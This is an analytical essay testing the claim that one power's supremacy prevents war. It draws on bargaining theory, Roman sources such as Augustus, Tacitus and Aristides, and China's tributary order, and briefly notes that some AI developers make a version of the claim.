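# Peace through dominance: the claim that one power's supremacy prevents war, from Rome to AI

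## The claim that dominance brings peace, and how to test it

Peace through dominance is the claim that wars stop when one actor becomes too strong for anyone to challenge. Roman emperors made it about Rome, Victorian writers about the British Empire and American officials about the United States, and some developers of artificial intelligence now make a version of it about whoever builds the most capable systems. People who make the claim usually assert four things at once:

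1. Dominance stops war inside the dominant power's own sphere, among the peoples it rules or leads.
2. Dominance stops war among the great powers, the few states strong enough to fight one another on something like equal terms.
3. The peace is worth what it costs to gain dominance and to keep it.
4. This particular actor should be the one to dominate.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An empire can keep the peace in its provinces and still fight its neighbours every summer. A dominant power can prevent a great war for decades, even though the wars that made it dominant killed more people than the peace saved. And someone who accepts that dominance brings a peace worth having has no reason to prefer one candidate over another. That is a problem for most people who make the argument, because they make it for their own side.

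### Words for dominance

Hegemony is leadership by one state strong enough to set the rules for others without ruling them directly. Empire is direct or indirect rule by one state over other peoples. Unipolarity is a system of states with only one great power. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) distinguish unipolarity from the other two because it describes who holds the material resources, while hegemony and empire describe political relationships. They count a state as a "pole" only if it has an especially large share of the resources that states use to get their way and also excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, the economy, the armed forces and the competence of its institutions. A state can outspend all others and still fail to get what it wants, and a calm period during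 its dominance may have little to do with its actions.

Debates about advanced AI have added two terms. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world with one highest decision-making authority that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Unlike a hegemon, which eventually loses its position, a singleton by definition has the means to keep it.

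### Four ways dominance might prevent war

Political scientists often trace war to anarchy, the lack of any authority above states to stop them from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that this explanation is incomplete. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not reach one. By the same reasoning, if dominance prevents wars, it must do so by removing something that keeps states from settling.

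One proposal is that dominance prevents war by making resistance hopeless. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who gave this idea its best-known form, wrote that a far more powerful state "need not fight at all to get what it wants" and that its opponent would be foolish to take up arms. *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) quotes this passage as the core of the case for preponderance.

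A dominant power might also settle disputes between other states. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust a truce, because there is no sheriff to enforce it. A hegemon can play sheriff between smaller states and hold them to bargains they could not otherwise rely on, though nobody holds the hegemon to its own bargains.

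The dominant power might instead disarm both sides. When attacking first brings a large military advantage, each side needs a bigger share of any settlement to resist the temptation to attack, and Fearon shows that if the advantage is large enough, no settlement can satisfy both. Disarmament removes that temptation, but it also leaves both sides unable to defend themselves against the power that disarmed them.

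These three mechanisms bear mostly on peace inside a sphere. The argument for peace among the great powers rests more on the idea that no rival will rise to challenge the leading one. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued along these lines that American preponderance was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was an American failure to stay involved abroad. The word "stable" blurs durability and peace, though a supremacy could last a century and see a war in every decade. Nuno Monteiro, who disputed Wohlforth's conclusion in *Unrest Assured*, avoided the word for that reason.

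### A strong state and a weak one

In Fearon's example of bargaining, two states, A and B, must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the full $100. If they are equally likely to win, each expects $30 from war (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The table uses his numbers for two states with unequal chances of winning, and then for a case where both sides are overconfident.

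| Situation | A expects from war | B expects from war | Whole-dollar splits both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, both judge them correctly | $30 | $30 | A gets $31 to $69 |
| A would win nine times in ten, both judge correctly | $70 | −$10 | A gets $71 to $100 |
| Equal chances, each overrates its own by 25 points | $55 | $55 | none |
| A would win nine times in ten, each overrates its own chances by up to 25 points | $80 | $15 | A gets $81 to $84 |

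When A is far stronger and both know it, B would rather hand over everything than fight. But the equal pair had plenty of peaceful splits too, so a deal doesn't require a gap in strength. A gap helps when the two sides misjudge their chances. Overconfidence that leaves equal rivals with no acceptable split still leaves one for the unequal pair, because A was already nearly certain to win and had little room to exaggerate. This fits the historian Geoffrey Blainey's remark, which Fearon quotes, that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon adds that rational leaders can go on disagreeing only if each knows something the other does not and has a reason to hide or misstate it. When one side is obviously stronger, leaders have less of this private information to hide.

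Powell built his model around two opposing effects. As A grows stronger, B becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but A also demands more. Suppose the two hold $50 each. At equal chances, war is worth only $30 to either side, so neither can credibly threaten it. Once A has a nine in ten chance of winning, war is worth $70 to it and its threat is credible. Suppose also that A does not know how much B minds fighting. If B minds the full $20 cost, it will yield everything. If B is so set on independence that it disregards the cost, it expects $10 from war and will fight if left with less. A can safely ask for $90, which B will accept either way. But if A thinks the chance that B will yield everything is better than two in three, it does better on average by demanding all $100 and risking war.

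Fear of a future gap in power can cause war in a different way. Suppose the $100 is available every year, and a war would destroy a fifth of every later payment, whoever wins. A and B are equally strong today, but both know that from next year A would win nine times in ten. If B fights now, it can expect $40 a year, half of what war leaves. If it waits, A can insist on the $72 a year it would then expect from fighting, which leaves B with $28. B does better to attack now, even if A offers it the whole $100 this year, provided that B cares enough about later years. A would gladly promise to keep its demands modest, but B cannot enforce the promise.

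*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that, in general, patient states go to war when the shift in their chances of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the share that war destroys. Here the product is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is larger than the 0.2 destroyed. If A's chances had risen only to seven in ten, the product would have been 0.16, and B could have counted on $44 a year and would have kept the peace.

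A preventive war therefore needs no misjudgement. It can start even when both sides agree about the odds, now and later, and know each other's motives. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. He thought such motives were more common in practice than fear of a surprise attack, and cited A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He also thought the rising state could avoid war by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, which a state that seeks dominance for the sake of peace has ruled out.

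### The theories behind the dispute

Organski's power transition theory predicts peace while one nation or coalition is so far ahead that a challenge is impractical, and danger when a challenger catches up with the leading state or overtakes it. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, Joshua Goldstein, a scholar of long cycles of war, called the approach conservative because its lesson is to protect the status quo and resist any erosion of American predominance. That lesson was bound to be welcome in the United States, where Organski taught, which is a reason to test the theory but doesn't make it wrong.

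Robert Gilpin agreed that a clear hierarchy is peaceful but concluded that it does not last. *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin 1988) takes its model from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. A stable system has a clear ranking of states, with an unchallenged hegemon at the top, but power then grows unevenly. In Greece, Athens drew strength from trade, sea power and empire while Sparta turned inward. The rising state comes into conflict with the hegemon, the other states form two blocs, and a small event sets off a crisis. The war that follows decides who will head the next hierarchy, and the process begins again. Gilpin, like Thucydides, compared this sequence to the course of a disease. He considered the structure of the system a necessary but not sufficient cause of such a war. Scholars in the related tradition of hegemonic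 stability theory stress what the leader supplies while its lead lasts, such as safe sea lanes and a dependable currency, which every state uses and no small state would pay for alone. In both theories, peace depends on the leader staying ahead, and uneven growth erodes its lead.

Balance-of-power theorists argue instead that peace is safest when no state can overpower the rest, because rough equality restrains every state's demands and, where there are several states, allows more coalitions to form against any bid for supremacy. Arnold Wolfers, whom Powell quotes, preferred a balance to "the hegemony even of those deemed peace-loving at the time". The words "at the time" are central to his objection, since a hegemon's government or intentions can change. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank that campaigns for a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that weaker states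 want to stay independent and have good historical reason to fear whoever might dominate them. If so, bids for dominance will meet resistance, which should be counted among the drawbacks of seeking dominance.

In Powell's model, war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power, whether that distribution is equal or lopsided, so the model supports neither camp. A long-established hegemon whose share already matches its strength has little to gain by force, while a newly dominant state living under terms its rivals wrote is dangerous. The model has only two states, whose strength is fixed, so it doesn't cover coalitions or the rise and decline of powers. Statistical studies have produced conflicting results, and Wohlforth (2014), in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, remarked that most scholars of international relations had long since given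 up looking for a simple causal link between the distribution of power and war.

### How *pax* became a label

Outside political science, people mostly make this argument with the Latin phrases Pax Romana, Pax Britannica and Pax Americana. Ali Parchami, a historian who teaches at Sandhurst, the British army's officer academy, studied the language of all three in *Hegemonic Peace and Empire*. He argues that *pax* has served to justify hegemonic foreign policy and to project power.

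The Latin word *pax* is related to *pacisci*, to conclude a pact, and originally meant an agreement that ended or prevented a war. Rome's agreements, however, nearly always ended in Roman hegemony, whatever form they took at the start, and Latin writers came to use verbs such as "impose" and "dictate" when discussing peace. Coins show the word entering politics. The dictator Sulla may have been the first to put *pax* on his, around 81 to 79 BC, to celebrate the end of a civil war. Julius Caesar did so in 44 BC, and Augustus after him. The Greek goddess of peace, Eirene, stood for the opposite of war and for treaties between parties with equal rights. Her Roman counterpart, Pax, was depicted with some of the same imagery, but on coins of the emperor Trajan, Pax has her right foot on the neck of a defeated enemy.

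Victorian and Edwardian writers who saw Britain as a new Rome adopted the word "pax", and it returned in arguments about a Pax Americana in Iraq after the fall of Saddam Hussein. Parchami finds that the governing elites of Rome, Britain and the United States used it loosely and disagreed among themselves about what it meant. Reusing the word also implies that the new order is the same sort of thing as the old one. Patrick O'Brien, in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession*, objects to scholars presenting the Pax Britannica as a precedent for American dominance. He notes that "hegemony" has been applied just as broadly, to Sung China, the Dutch United Provinces, Venice and Genoa. A term that covers both Genoa and the United States cannot explain much about why either was at peace, if it was.

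### Four questions for every case

One way to test the claim is to ask who was at peace. People who say dominance brings peace tend to count the wars that did not happen between the powers they care about, and to leave out frontier campaigns, revolts, and the conquests that built the dominant power's sphere. A dominant power can prevent war between great powers without preventing war in general.

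A test of the claim should also count the burdens of winning and holding dominance, and ask who bore them. The burdens of winning it include any preventive wars that the rise provoked. Those of holding it include the continuing expense of forces large enough to discourage every challenger. Powell shows that this expense can itself give a state a reason to fight, if it expects one war to remove a threat to cost less than deterring it forever.

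If Fearon is right that there is nearly always a settlement both sides would prefer to war, then most pairs of states will be at peace most of the time, even without a hegemon. Exhaustion after a great war, distance, or weapons too terrible to use could each also produce a period of peace that happens to coincide with one power's supremacy. A fair test compares the dominant power's era with other times, or its sphere with places outside it.

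The last test is how the peace ended. The claim that a supremacy kept the peace is much stronger if that supremacy gave way without a great war than if it ended in a war as large as those it was supposed to prevent. In Gilpin's cycle, supremacy usually ends in such a war, and the calm beforehand helps bring it about because the challenger grows during that time.

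## Rome: peace won by victories

Augustus, who became Rome's first emperor by winning its civil wars, described his achievements in the *Res Gestae*, which survives as an inscription in Ancyra (now Ankara). Chapter 13 is about the shrine of Janus, near the Senate House. By tradition, its doors stood open whenever Rome was at war. Augustus wrote that the Romans' ancestors wanted them closed when "peace had been achieved by victories" on land and sea throughout the empire. He added that they had been closed only twice before he was born, and that the senate decreed their closing three times while he led the state.

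By Augustus's own test, Rome was at war for much of his reign. The doors of Janus were closed at most three times in four decades, and perhaps only twice. According to Caroline Barron's *Res Gestae Divi Augusti, chapter 13*, the historians Ronald Syme and Ronald Ridley suspected that the third closing never took place and that Augustus wrote "decreed" to hide this. The two secure dates are 29 BC, after the defeat of Mark Antony and Cleopatra, and 25 BC, after a war in northern Spain, so the doors must have opened again in between. A late Roman writer put the third closing in 2 BC, when Roman armies were fighting on the Rhine and the Danube.

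The inscription also exists in Greek, for the eastern provinces. There the translators dropped the victories and wrote only that land and sea were at peace under the Romans. They also softened the heading, which in Latin, as Livius' *Augustus, Res Gestae* gives it, credits Augustus with placing the whole world under the sovereignty of the Roman people. So Greek subjects read a gentler account of the peace than Romans did. (Dante later used the reign as proof that the world needs a single ruler.)

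Virgil, who wrote the *Aeneid* in the decade after the civil wars, gave the same idea its best-known form. Aeneas, the legendary ancestor of the Romans, visits the underworld, where his dead father Anchises shows him his descendants. In Poetry in Translation's version, Anchises tells the Romans to rule the nations, to crown peace with law, and "to spare the conquered, and subdue the proud". These lines describe foreigners only as conquered or proud, and don't mention neighbours whom Rome leaves alone. Anchises has just begged Caesar and Pompey not to turn Rome's strength against itself. Kimberley Fowler (2023), in *Virgil, Aeneid VI.756-853*, describes a "pessimistic" school of critics, among them Richard Jenkyns, who notice that Anchises leaves sculpture, oratory and astronomy to other peoples, as though Rome had given up the arts in exchange for power.

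### Cerialis's argument

The fullest ancient version of the argument is a speech to people who had just lost a revolt. In AD 69, while four men in turn held the Roman throne, a Batavian prince and former Roman officer named Civilis led a rising on the lower Rhine. Officers from two tribes in north-eastern Gaul, the Treviri and the Lingones, joined him and made Roman legions swear loyalty to a "Gallic Empire". The next year Petilius Cerialis, a general sent by the new emperor Vespasian, took Trier, the chief town of the Treviri. He stopped his soldiers from plundering it and called an assembly. Tacitus tells the story in *The Histories*, which he finished around AD 110, and he made up the speech himself. In A. S. Kline's translation of 2016 the argument runs like this:

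1. The Romans came to Gaul because the Gauls invited them. The Gauls had worn themselves out fighting each other, and the Germans they had called in to help had enslaved friend and foe alike.
2. The legions are on the Rhine to protect Gaul from the next German conqueror, and Italy's safety is not the reason.
3. The rebels' talk of freedom is a pretext, because everyone who wants to enslave others uses the word.
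4. Gaul had endless kings and wars until it submitted to Rome. All that Rome asks in return is that the Gauls pay for the peace, because "there is no quiet among nations without armies, no armies without pay", and no pay without taxes.
5. Everything else is shared. Gauls command legions and govern provinces. They enjoy the benefits of good emperors, while cruel ones mostly hurt the people nearest to them. Subjects should put up with greedy rulers as they put up with bad harvests.
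6. The rebel leaders would be no gentler, and they would need just as much tax to hold off the Germans and the Britons.
7. If the Romans were driven out, all nations would go to war with one another. The empire took eight hundred years to build and would ruin whoever destroyed it. The Gauls would be in the most danger, because they have the gold.

Cerialis then tells his audience to choose security and obedience over defiance and ruin.

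The first point is weak. It goes back to Caesar's own account of 58 BC, in which Gallic envoys ask him for help against Ariovistus, a Germanic king. But as Marie Roux notes in *Tacitus Histories IV.73-74*, Ariovistus claims in the same account that Gauls had invited him too. A request to remove one king also does not explain why Caesar went on to conquer all of Gaul.

Cerialis's claim that everything else is shared is partly true. Some provincials became citizens, officers and governors, although scholars disagree about whether Tacitus exaggerated how many. The best-known Gallic governor of those years, Julius Vindex, used his position to rebel against Nero in 68. But Italians did not pay the tax that Cerialis defends. Roux also reports Hervé Inglebert's observation that the speech addresses only Gauls who held Roman citizenship, leaving out the many who did not. When Cerialis promises that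 "victor and vanquished alike have equal rights", he still refers to the Gauls as the vanquished. Civilis had called Roman rule slavery, and Myles Lavan, a historian of Roman imperialism, points out that Cerialis never denies it.

The forecast of war among all nations is much stronger, and Tacitus gives evidence for it. Before Trier fell, envoys from the Gallic tribes had met to decide whether to join the revolt. They asked who would lead the war, who would hold command, and where the capital would be if they won. Some boasted of their treaties with Rome, others of their wealth or ancient descent, and they disliked the proposed future so much that they preferred to stay under Roman rule. The Lingones had already attacked a neighbouring tribe that stayed loyal to Rome. This is an example of Fearon's problem of the missing sheriff, since the Gauls could not trust one another with power and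 did not have to under Roman rule.

Cerialis does not mention the danger of Roman armies fighting each other, which was a strange omission in AD 70. When his own soldiers asked for permission to plunder Trier, they reminded him of Cremona, an Italian city that a Roman army had destroyed only months earlier. The revolt spread because Rome looked weak, and Roux writes that news of a fire in Rome's great temple on the Capitol encouraged the Gallic officers to rise. Dominance of this kind deters people only while they believe in it. The war was also not over, although Cerialis had told the assembly it was. Civilis and Classicus, one of the Gallic officers, wrote to tell him that Vespasian was dead and to offer him rule over Gaul. He did not reply, and soon afterwards they attacked his camp while he was spending the night elsewhere.

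### Calgacus and Aristides

Tacitus also wrote the most famous attack on the Roman peace, in his biography of his father-in-law Agricola, who governed Britain from 77 to 84. Before the last battle of the campaign in Scotland, a Caledonian chief named Calgacus tells his army that the Romans give robbery and slaughter the false name of empire, and that "they make a solitude and call it peace". *Galgacus*, an online extract that uses an older spelling of his name, gives the full speech. In it he also complains that the Romans take goods as tribute, harvests for their granaries and young men for their armies abroad. He says that ordinary slaves are bought once and then fed by their masters, while Britain pays every day for its own enslavement. Cerialis presents the same taxation as the price of quiet.

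Nobody knows what the real Calgacus said, or whether Tacitus agreed with the words he gave him. Syme thought the speech showed Tacitus's awareness that Roman rule had two sides. Later scholars are more doubtful, and *Tacitus Agricola XXIX-XXXII*, a commentary from the same project as Roux's, agrees with them, because Roman historians had long written speeches for Rome's enemies and a fierce opponent made Agricola's victory look better. Calgacus also predicts that the Gauls, Germans and Britons in the Roman army will desert, but in the battle they do most of the fighting for Rome. But Lavan has found that Tacitus uses the language of slavery in his own voice when he describes the conquered, so he did not reserve the comparison with slavery for Rome's enemies.

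Both speeches therefore show what an educated Roman could imagine, but they are not good evidence of what Gauls or Britons thought. Tacitus was a senator who had governed a province, and his career depended on the emperors. His translator W. Hamilton Fyfe, in an introduction reproduced by Project Gutenberg, concluded that Tacitus regretted the loss of political freedom but still believed that peace required a monarch.

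Aelius Aristides was an unusual provincial, a Greek orator whose rich landowning family, in what is now Turkey, had held Roman citizenship for decades. He delivered *To Rome*, a speech in praise of the empire, in the capital in either 143 or 154/155. In it he compares the empire with its predecessors. He says the Persian kings ruled by terror, and Athens and Sparta wore themselves out fighting over islands and capes without either holding first place for a generation. Under Rome, he claims, governors don't fight one another and cities don't take sides in their quarrels. Governors serve fixed terms, their subjects can appeal against them, and they fear the emperor so much that he can run the world by letter. "All the world quietly obeys," Aristides tells his audience approvingly. He adds that the Greek cities have come to think of their old wars as a bad dream.

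Aristides had every reason to flatter, but Laurent Pernot, in *Aelius Aristides' Speech Regarding Rome*, finds reservations behind the praise and a steady emphasis on Greek identity. Some of what Aristides described was also true. The Greek cities had fought one another for centuries, and under the emperors they stopped. They still quarrelled over titles and precedence, and Aristides wrote another speech urging them to reconcile.

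### Where the peace held

After Augustus annexed Egypt in 30 BC, no independent state on the Mediterranean was strong enough to fight Rome. Wars between states had been fought along its shores in almost every decade before then, but for about two centuries they nearly vanished. This decline follows almost by definition, because the states that used to fight each other had become provinces or clients of Rome.

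Roman dominance made violence inside the empire rarer but did not end it. The two centuries included Boudica's revolt in Britain, three Jewish revolts, the Batavian war, and the civil wars of 69 and the 190s. Peace on the frontiers was only occasional. Trajan conquered Dacia, roughly modern Romania, between 101 and 106, and Marcus Aurelius spent much of his reign fighting on the Danube. Rome also had no lasting peace with its only near-equal neighbour, the Parthian empire in Iran and Mesopotamia, which it fought under Trajan, under Marcus Aurelius and again in the 190s.

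How peaceful the Pax Romana looks depends partly on its start date. Fowler and Samuele Rocca (2023), in *Aelius Aristides, The Roman Oration (extracts)*, date it from 96 to 180, while many other writers begin with Augustus. A start in 96 leaves out the civil war of 69 and the siege of Jerusalem but includes the Dacian wars and the Jewish revolt of 132.

### What it cost, and who paid

Ancient writers give death tolls for several of these wars, but the figures are unreliable. Plutarch, a Greek biographer writing about 150 years after Caesar's conquest of Gaul, reported that a million people were killed there and another million captured. Pliny the Elder gave 1,192,000 dead for all of Caesar's battles outside the civil wars. Both totals probably go back to Caesar's own claims, and he had reason to exaggerate because Roman generals won honours for killing large numbers of enemies. Even if the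 true death toll in Gaul was only a quarter of Plutarch's figure, 250,000 people died there in under ten years.

The historian Josephus, a Jewish commander who went over to the Romans and knew the war at first hand, reported 1.1 million dead in the siege of Jerusalem and 97,000 prisoners in the whole of the Jewish revolt that began in 66. But Tacitus thought that only 600,000 people were in the city, and many modern historians doubt that it could have held even that many. The number of prisoners is more believable, because captives were property and had to be counted. For the war of 132 to 135, Cassius Dio, a Roman senator of the early third century, gave 580,000 Jews killed in the fighting and 985 villages destroyed. His account survives only in a Byzantine summary, but in 2021 Dvir Raviv and Chaim Ben David compared it with the archaeological remains of villages and judged it more credible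 than scholars had assumed.

The evidence for Dacia is a late report of 500,000 prisoners that goes back to Trajan's doctor. Many scholars suspect that a copyist multiplied the number by ten. Dio reports 40,000 dead on each side in a single battle near Cremona in the civil war of 69, but Tacitus, the fullest source for that year, gives no total. No figures survive for most of the frontier wars.

These numbers cannot be added up or weighed against the wars that Gallic tribes and Greek cities would have fought without Rome. It is easier to tell who suffered and who benefited. The Gauls whom Caesar killed or sold into slavery got nothing from the peace that Cerialis praised 120 years later. Their descendants benefited from it and paid taxes for it, which supported some 300,000 soldiers. People beyond the frontier and in Judaea suffered wars while much of the Mediterranean had none.

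Historians who ask whether provincials were safer under Rome mostly answer yes, once the conquest was over. Adrian Goldsworthy's *Pax Romana* (2016) agrees that the Romans were aggressive conquerors and that millions died or were enslaved as they built their empire. It still concludes that the peace was real, and that some of the empire's regions have never since gone so many generations without a major war. Hannah Cornwell's *Pax and the Politics of Peace* (2017) is more about the word than about safety. It traces how rivals in the civil wars competed to speak for peace before Augustus made it his own, so that bringing peace became part of the claim to rule. Lavan has studied the related verb *pacare*, to pacify, which Romans used for conquering people. This work does not refute Goldsworthy, since a ruler can use a self-serving word for something that exists. But "peace" in a Roman text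 often means only that a people has stopped resisting, so a Roman writer's report of peace is not evidence that the people were safe.

### The third century

In 235 mutinous soldiers killed the emperor Severus Alexander. Over the next fifty years Rome had more than twenty emperors, and most of them died violently. The Goths killed Decius in battle in 251. The Persians, whose new Sasanian dynasty had replaced the Parthians, captured Valerian in 260. Gaul, Britain and Spain then broke away under their own emperors, and around 270 the Syrian city of Palmyra took over much of the east. Aurelian reunited the empire by 274, and Diocletian, who came to power in 284, gave it a more lasting order.

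Cerialis had predicted that war would follow if Rome fell, but in the third century war came while Rome still stood, much of it between Roman armies. His premises, that peace needs armies and armies need pay, help explain why. An army large enough to guard a frontier is also large enough to make its general emperor, and soldiers will back the general who pays best. Rome had no settled rule of succession to prevent this, and its dominance of the Mediterranean made the throne more worth fighting over.

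Rome's neighbours had also changed. Peter Heather, a historian of the later empire, argues that centuries of Roman pressure, trade and subsidies turned the small tribes across the Rhine and the Danube into larger and more dangerous coalitions. If he is right, the methods Rome used to keep the frontier quiet helped to create its later enemies. Gilpin's cycle fits poorly here, since no single rival rose to challenge Rome for supremacy. The emperors faced Persia in the east, coalitions on the northern frontier and rebel generals at home, often at the same time, and every army they moved to meet one threat left a gap for another. In 271 Aurelian began building a wall to defend the city of Rome itself.

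## China's tributary order, 1368 to 1841

Unlike the Mediterranean states that Rome absorbed, Korea, Vietnam and Japan kept their own rulers, laws and armies beside a much larger China. They rarely fought China or each other between 1368, when the Ming dynasty came to power, and the Opium War with Britain, which began in 1839. Because they remained separate states that could have gone to war, this is the strongest case from outside the West for the claim that dominance prevents war. The political scientist David Kang, in *East Asia before the West*, counts only two large wars among the four countries in this period. In Europe during the same centuries, some of the great powers were at war with each other in most years.

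### Rank, recognition and trade

Historians usually call China's arrangements with its neighbours the tributary system, a modern phrase that no Chinese dynasty used. Perdue (2015), in *The Tenacious Tributary System*, complains that the phrase became popular because it contrasts a timeless Chinese approach to foreign relations with a "normal" Western one. Smith (2013), in *Mapping China and the Question of a China-Centered Tributary System*, thinks such critics have neglected the valuable research of John K. Fairbank, the American historian who did most to spread the idea.

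The emperor's authority rested on the Mandate of Heaven. *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?* (Kang 2014) describes the belief that Heaven chose a man of outstanding virtue to rule "all under Heaven", and that famine or rebellion showed he had lost its favour. There could be only one Son of Heaven, so harmony required every other ruler to acknowledge him and accept a lower rank. In return, the emperor let a dutiful king govern his own country. Hongwu, the first Ming emperor, gave his heirs a list of fifteen countries "not to be invaded", including Korea, Vietnam and Japan.

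Hongwu also had practical reasons for restraint. Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, the fullest critique of Kang's argument, notes that he had learned from the overreach of the Mongols, who ruled China before him and failed to conquer Vietnam and Japan. He still made threats, reminding the Japanese in 1376 that his ships could reach them in five days with a good wind. A Japanese prince, Kanenaga, answered in 1382 that "the world is the world's world; it does not belong to a single ruler".

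Investiture was the ceremony by which the Chinese emperor recognised a foreign king as the lawful ruler of his country, which helped the king against rivals at home. Baldanza's *Ming China and Vietnam* opens with Nguyen Phuc Anh, who founded a new Vietnamese dynasty in 1802 and asked the Qing, the dynasty that had replaced the Ming, for recognition. He wanted to call his country Nam Viet. An ancient kingdom of that name had included part of southern China, so the Qing court reversed the words, and the country became Viet Nam. He reigned as an emperor at home, although the Qing recognised him as a king.

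Kings also sent missions with gifts to the Chinese capital. A higher rank allowed a country more frequent missions and better trading privileges. Vietnam, which ranked highest in Southeast Asia, sent 74 missions under the Ming and 42 under the Qing up to 1839, about one every four years. A mission could include hundreds of people and usually spent six months in Beijing. The Ming allowed foreign trade only through these missions, so accepting a low rank could be profitable. In 1401 the shogun Ashikaga Yoshimitsu signed himself "subject, the king of Japan" because he wanted trade revenue for his power struggles at home. Generations of the Japanese elite denounced him for it.

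### What Kang and his co-authors counted

Kang's main source for China is a chronology of its wars by the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese army's research institute. He also uses a South Korean equivalent. Both draw on annals that royal courts kept at the time. Each entry is a single incident, from a pirate raid to a major battle, so one long war produces many entries. For 1368 to 1841 he finds 331 uses of force between China and outsiders. Of these, 244 were against the peoples of the Central Asian steppe, 61 were pirate raids and 26 were large battles between states. Korea's record has 327 incidents, 100 of them from the Japanese invasion of the 1590s.

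*Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu, 2016) enlarged the collection to more than 1,100 entries. It attributed the peace to a hierarchy that all sides accepted within a shared Confucian worldview, rather than to China's greater power alone. *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy* (Kang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) added Vietnam, using a history that the Vietnamese court commissioned in 1859. The history gives no casualty figures, so the researchers judged from its descriptions whether a clash was a war or a border skirmish. Of the 279 violent incidents they coded between 1365 and 1789, 69 per cent were internal, mostly revolts and struggles for the throne. Their table shows interstate war in 39 of the 424 years, but their introduction gives the figure as 27.

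They also found little sign that Vietnam's rulers prepared for a Chinese attack, and conclude that China was not a major worry. But China appears in the Vietnamese record more often than any other foreign state, mostly because of one long occupation. Evidence from Korea gives their reading some support. According to *Big Heads, Bird Guns and Gunpowder Bellicosity*, a dissertation on the Korean army, peace under the Qing was one reason Korea cut its military spending, along with a shrinking tax base and aristocratic resistance to tax reform.

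This evidence cannot show that the hierarchy caused the peace. Kang and his co-authors acknowledge this for Vietnam, because China ranked above it throughout the period, which leaves no time without a hierarchy for comparison. Geography also biases the comparison with Europe in the hierarchy's favor. Of the six possible pairs among the four countries, only China and Korea and China and Vietnam shared a land border. Distance is enough to explain why Vietnam and Japan never fought.

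### The occupation of Vietnam and the invasion of Korea

In 1400 a Vietnamese minister, Hồ Quý Ly, overthrew the Trần dynasty, which China had recognised. A member of the Trần family appealed to the Ming emperor Yongle, who sent an envoy and some troops to put a Trần back on the throne. The Vietnamese wiped out the envoy's party just over the border. Yongle was furious and asked, if he did not punish this, "what are our armies for?" He sent 215,000 men, won, and made Vietnam a Chinese province.

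The Ming occupation of Vietnam lasted two decades. Lê Lợi, who led the resistance, lost badly in 1422 but wore the Ming down with guerrilla attacks on their supply lines, and by 1427 a later emperor had decided to withdraw. Lê Lợi then promised to pay tribute and be "content with my rank of vassal", and the Ming recognised him as king in 1431. James A. Anderson's *The Ming Invasion of Vietnam, 1407–1427* (2020) describes how the invasion displaced the old elite of the Red River Delta and gave Lê Lợi's men from further south the chance to unite the country.

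The second war on Kang's list began in 1592, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had just unified Japan, landed some 160,000 men in Korea, intending to go on and conquer China. Ming armies came to Korea's aid, and the Japanese left in 1598 after Hideyoshi's death. China protected its tributary, but China's size had not deterred the attack. Hui cites the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang's estimate that the war cost the Ming more than 7.8 million taels of silver, about two years of national income. Taxes to fund the war set off rebellions, and the exhausted dynasty could not hold off the Manchus, a people from the north-east who overthrew it and ruled China as the Qing.

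### Whose wars count

Chinese officials have an interest in a low count of China's past wars. In 2010 State Councillor Dai Bingguo declared that China "never sought expansion or hegemony". Premier Zhou Enlai had told Henry Kissinger in 1971 that China used to have "an expansionist tradition", but he also had a motive, because he was contrasting old China with his socialist government.

Hui agrees that peace among the four countries was long, but she disputes Kang's count of wars. His book lists six major wars and treats only two as wars between "Sinicized" states, meaning states that had adopted Chinese institutions and ideas. His table classes the Manchus as outsiders when they invade Korea in 1627 and 1637 and when they conquer China, but as "Chinese" when they conquer Xinjiang. It also leaves out the Qing invasion of Vietnam in 1788, which aimed to restore a king whom rebels had driven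 out. A Vietnamese army routed the invaders. Chinese records list 8,000 invading troops, of whom 5,000 came home, while Vietnamese records give a force of 200,000.

| Fighting included, 1368 to 1841 | Total |
|---|---|
| Wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan, by Kang's count | 2 wars |
| The same, plus the Qing expedition to Vietnam | 3 wars |
| The same, plus the Manchu conquest of China and two invasions of Korea | 6 wars |
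| Every use of force between China and outsiders in Kang's data | 331 incidents |

The Manchu invasion of Korea in 1637 is the hardest of these wars to leave out, because it was fought over who stood at the top of the tributary order. The Manchu ruler had proclaimed himself emperor the year before, and Korea, loyal to the Ming, would not accept him. His army forced the Korean king to submit and send his tribute to the Manchus from then on.

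China did not reliably protect its other tributaries either. In 1471 Vietnam sacked the capital of Champa, a Ming tributary on its southern border, and in 1609 a Japanese lord conquered the Ryukyu Islands, another Ming tributary. The Ming sent no army in either case. In the 1760s the Qing themselves repeatedly invaded Burma without success.

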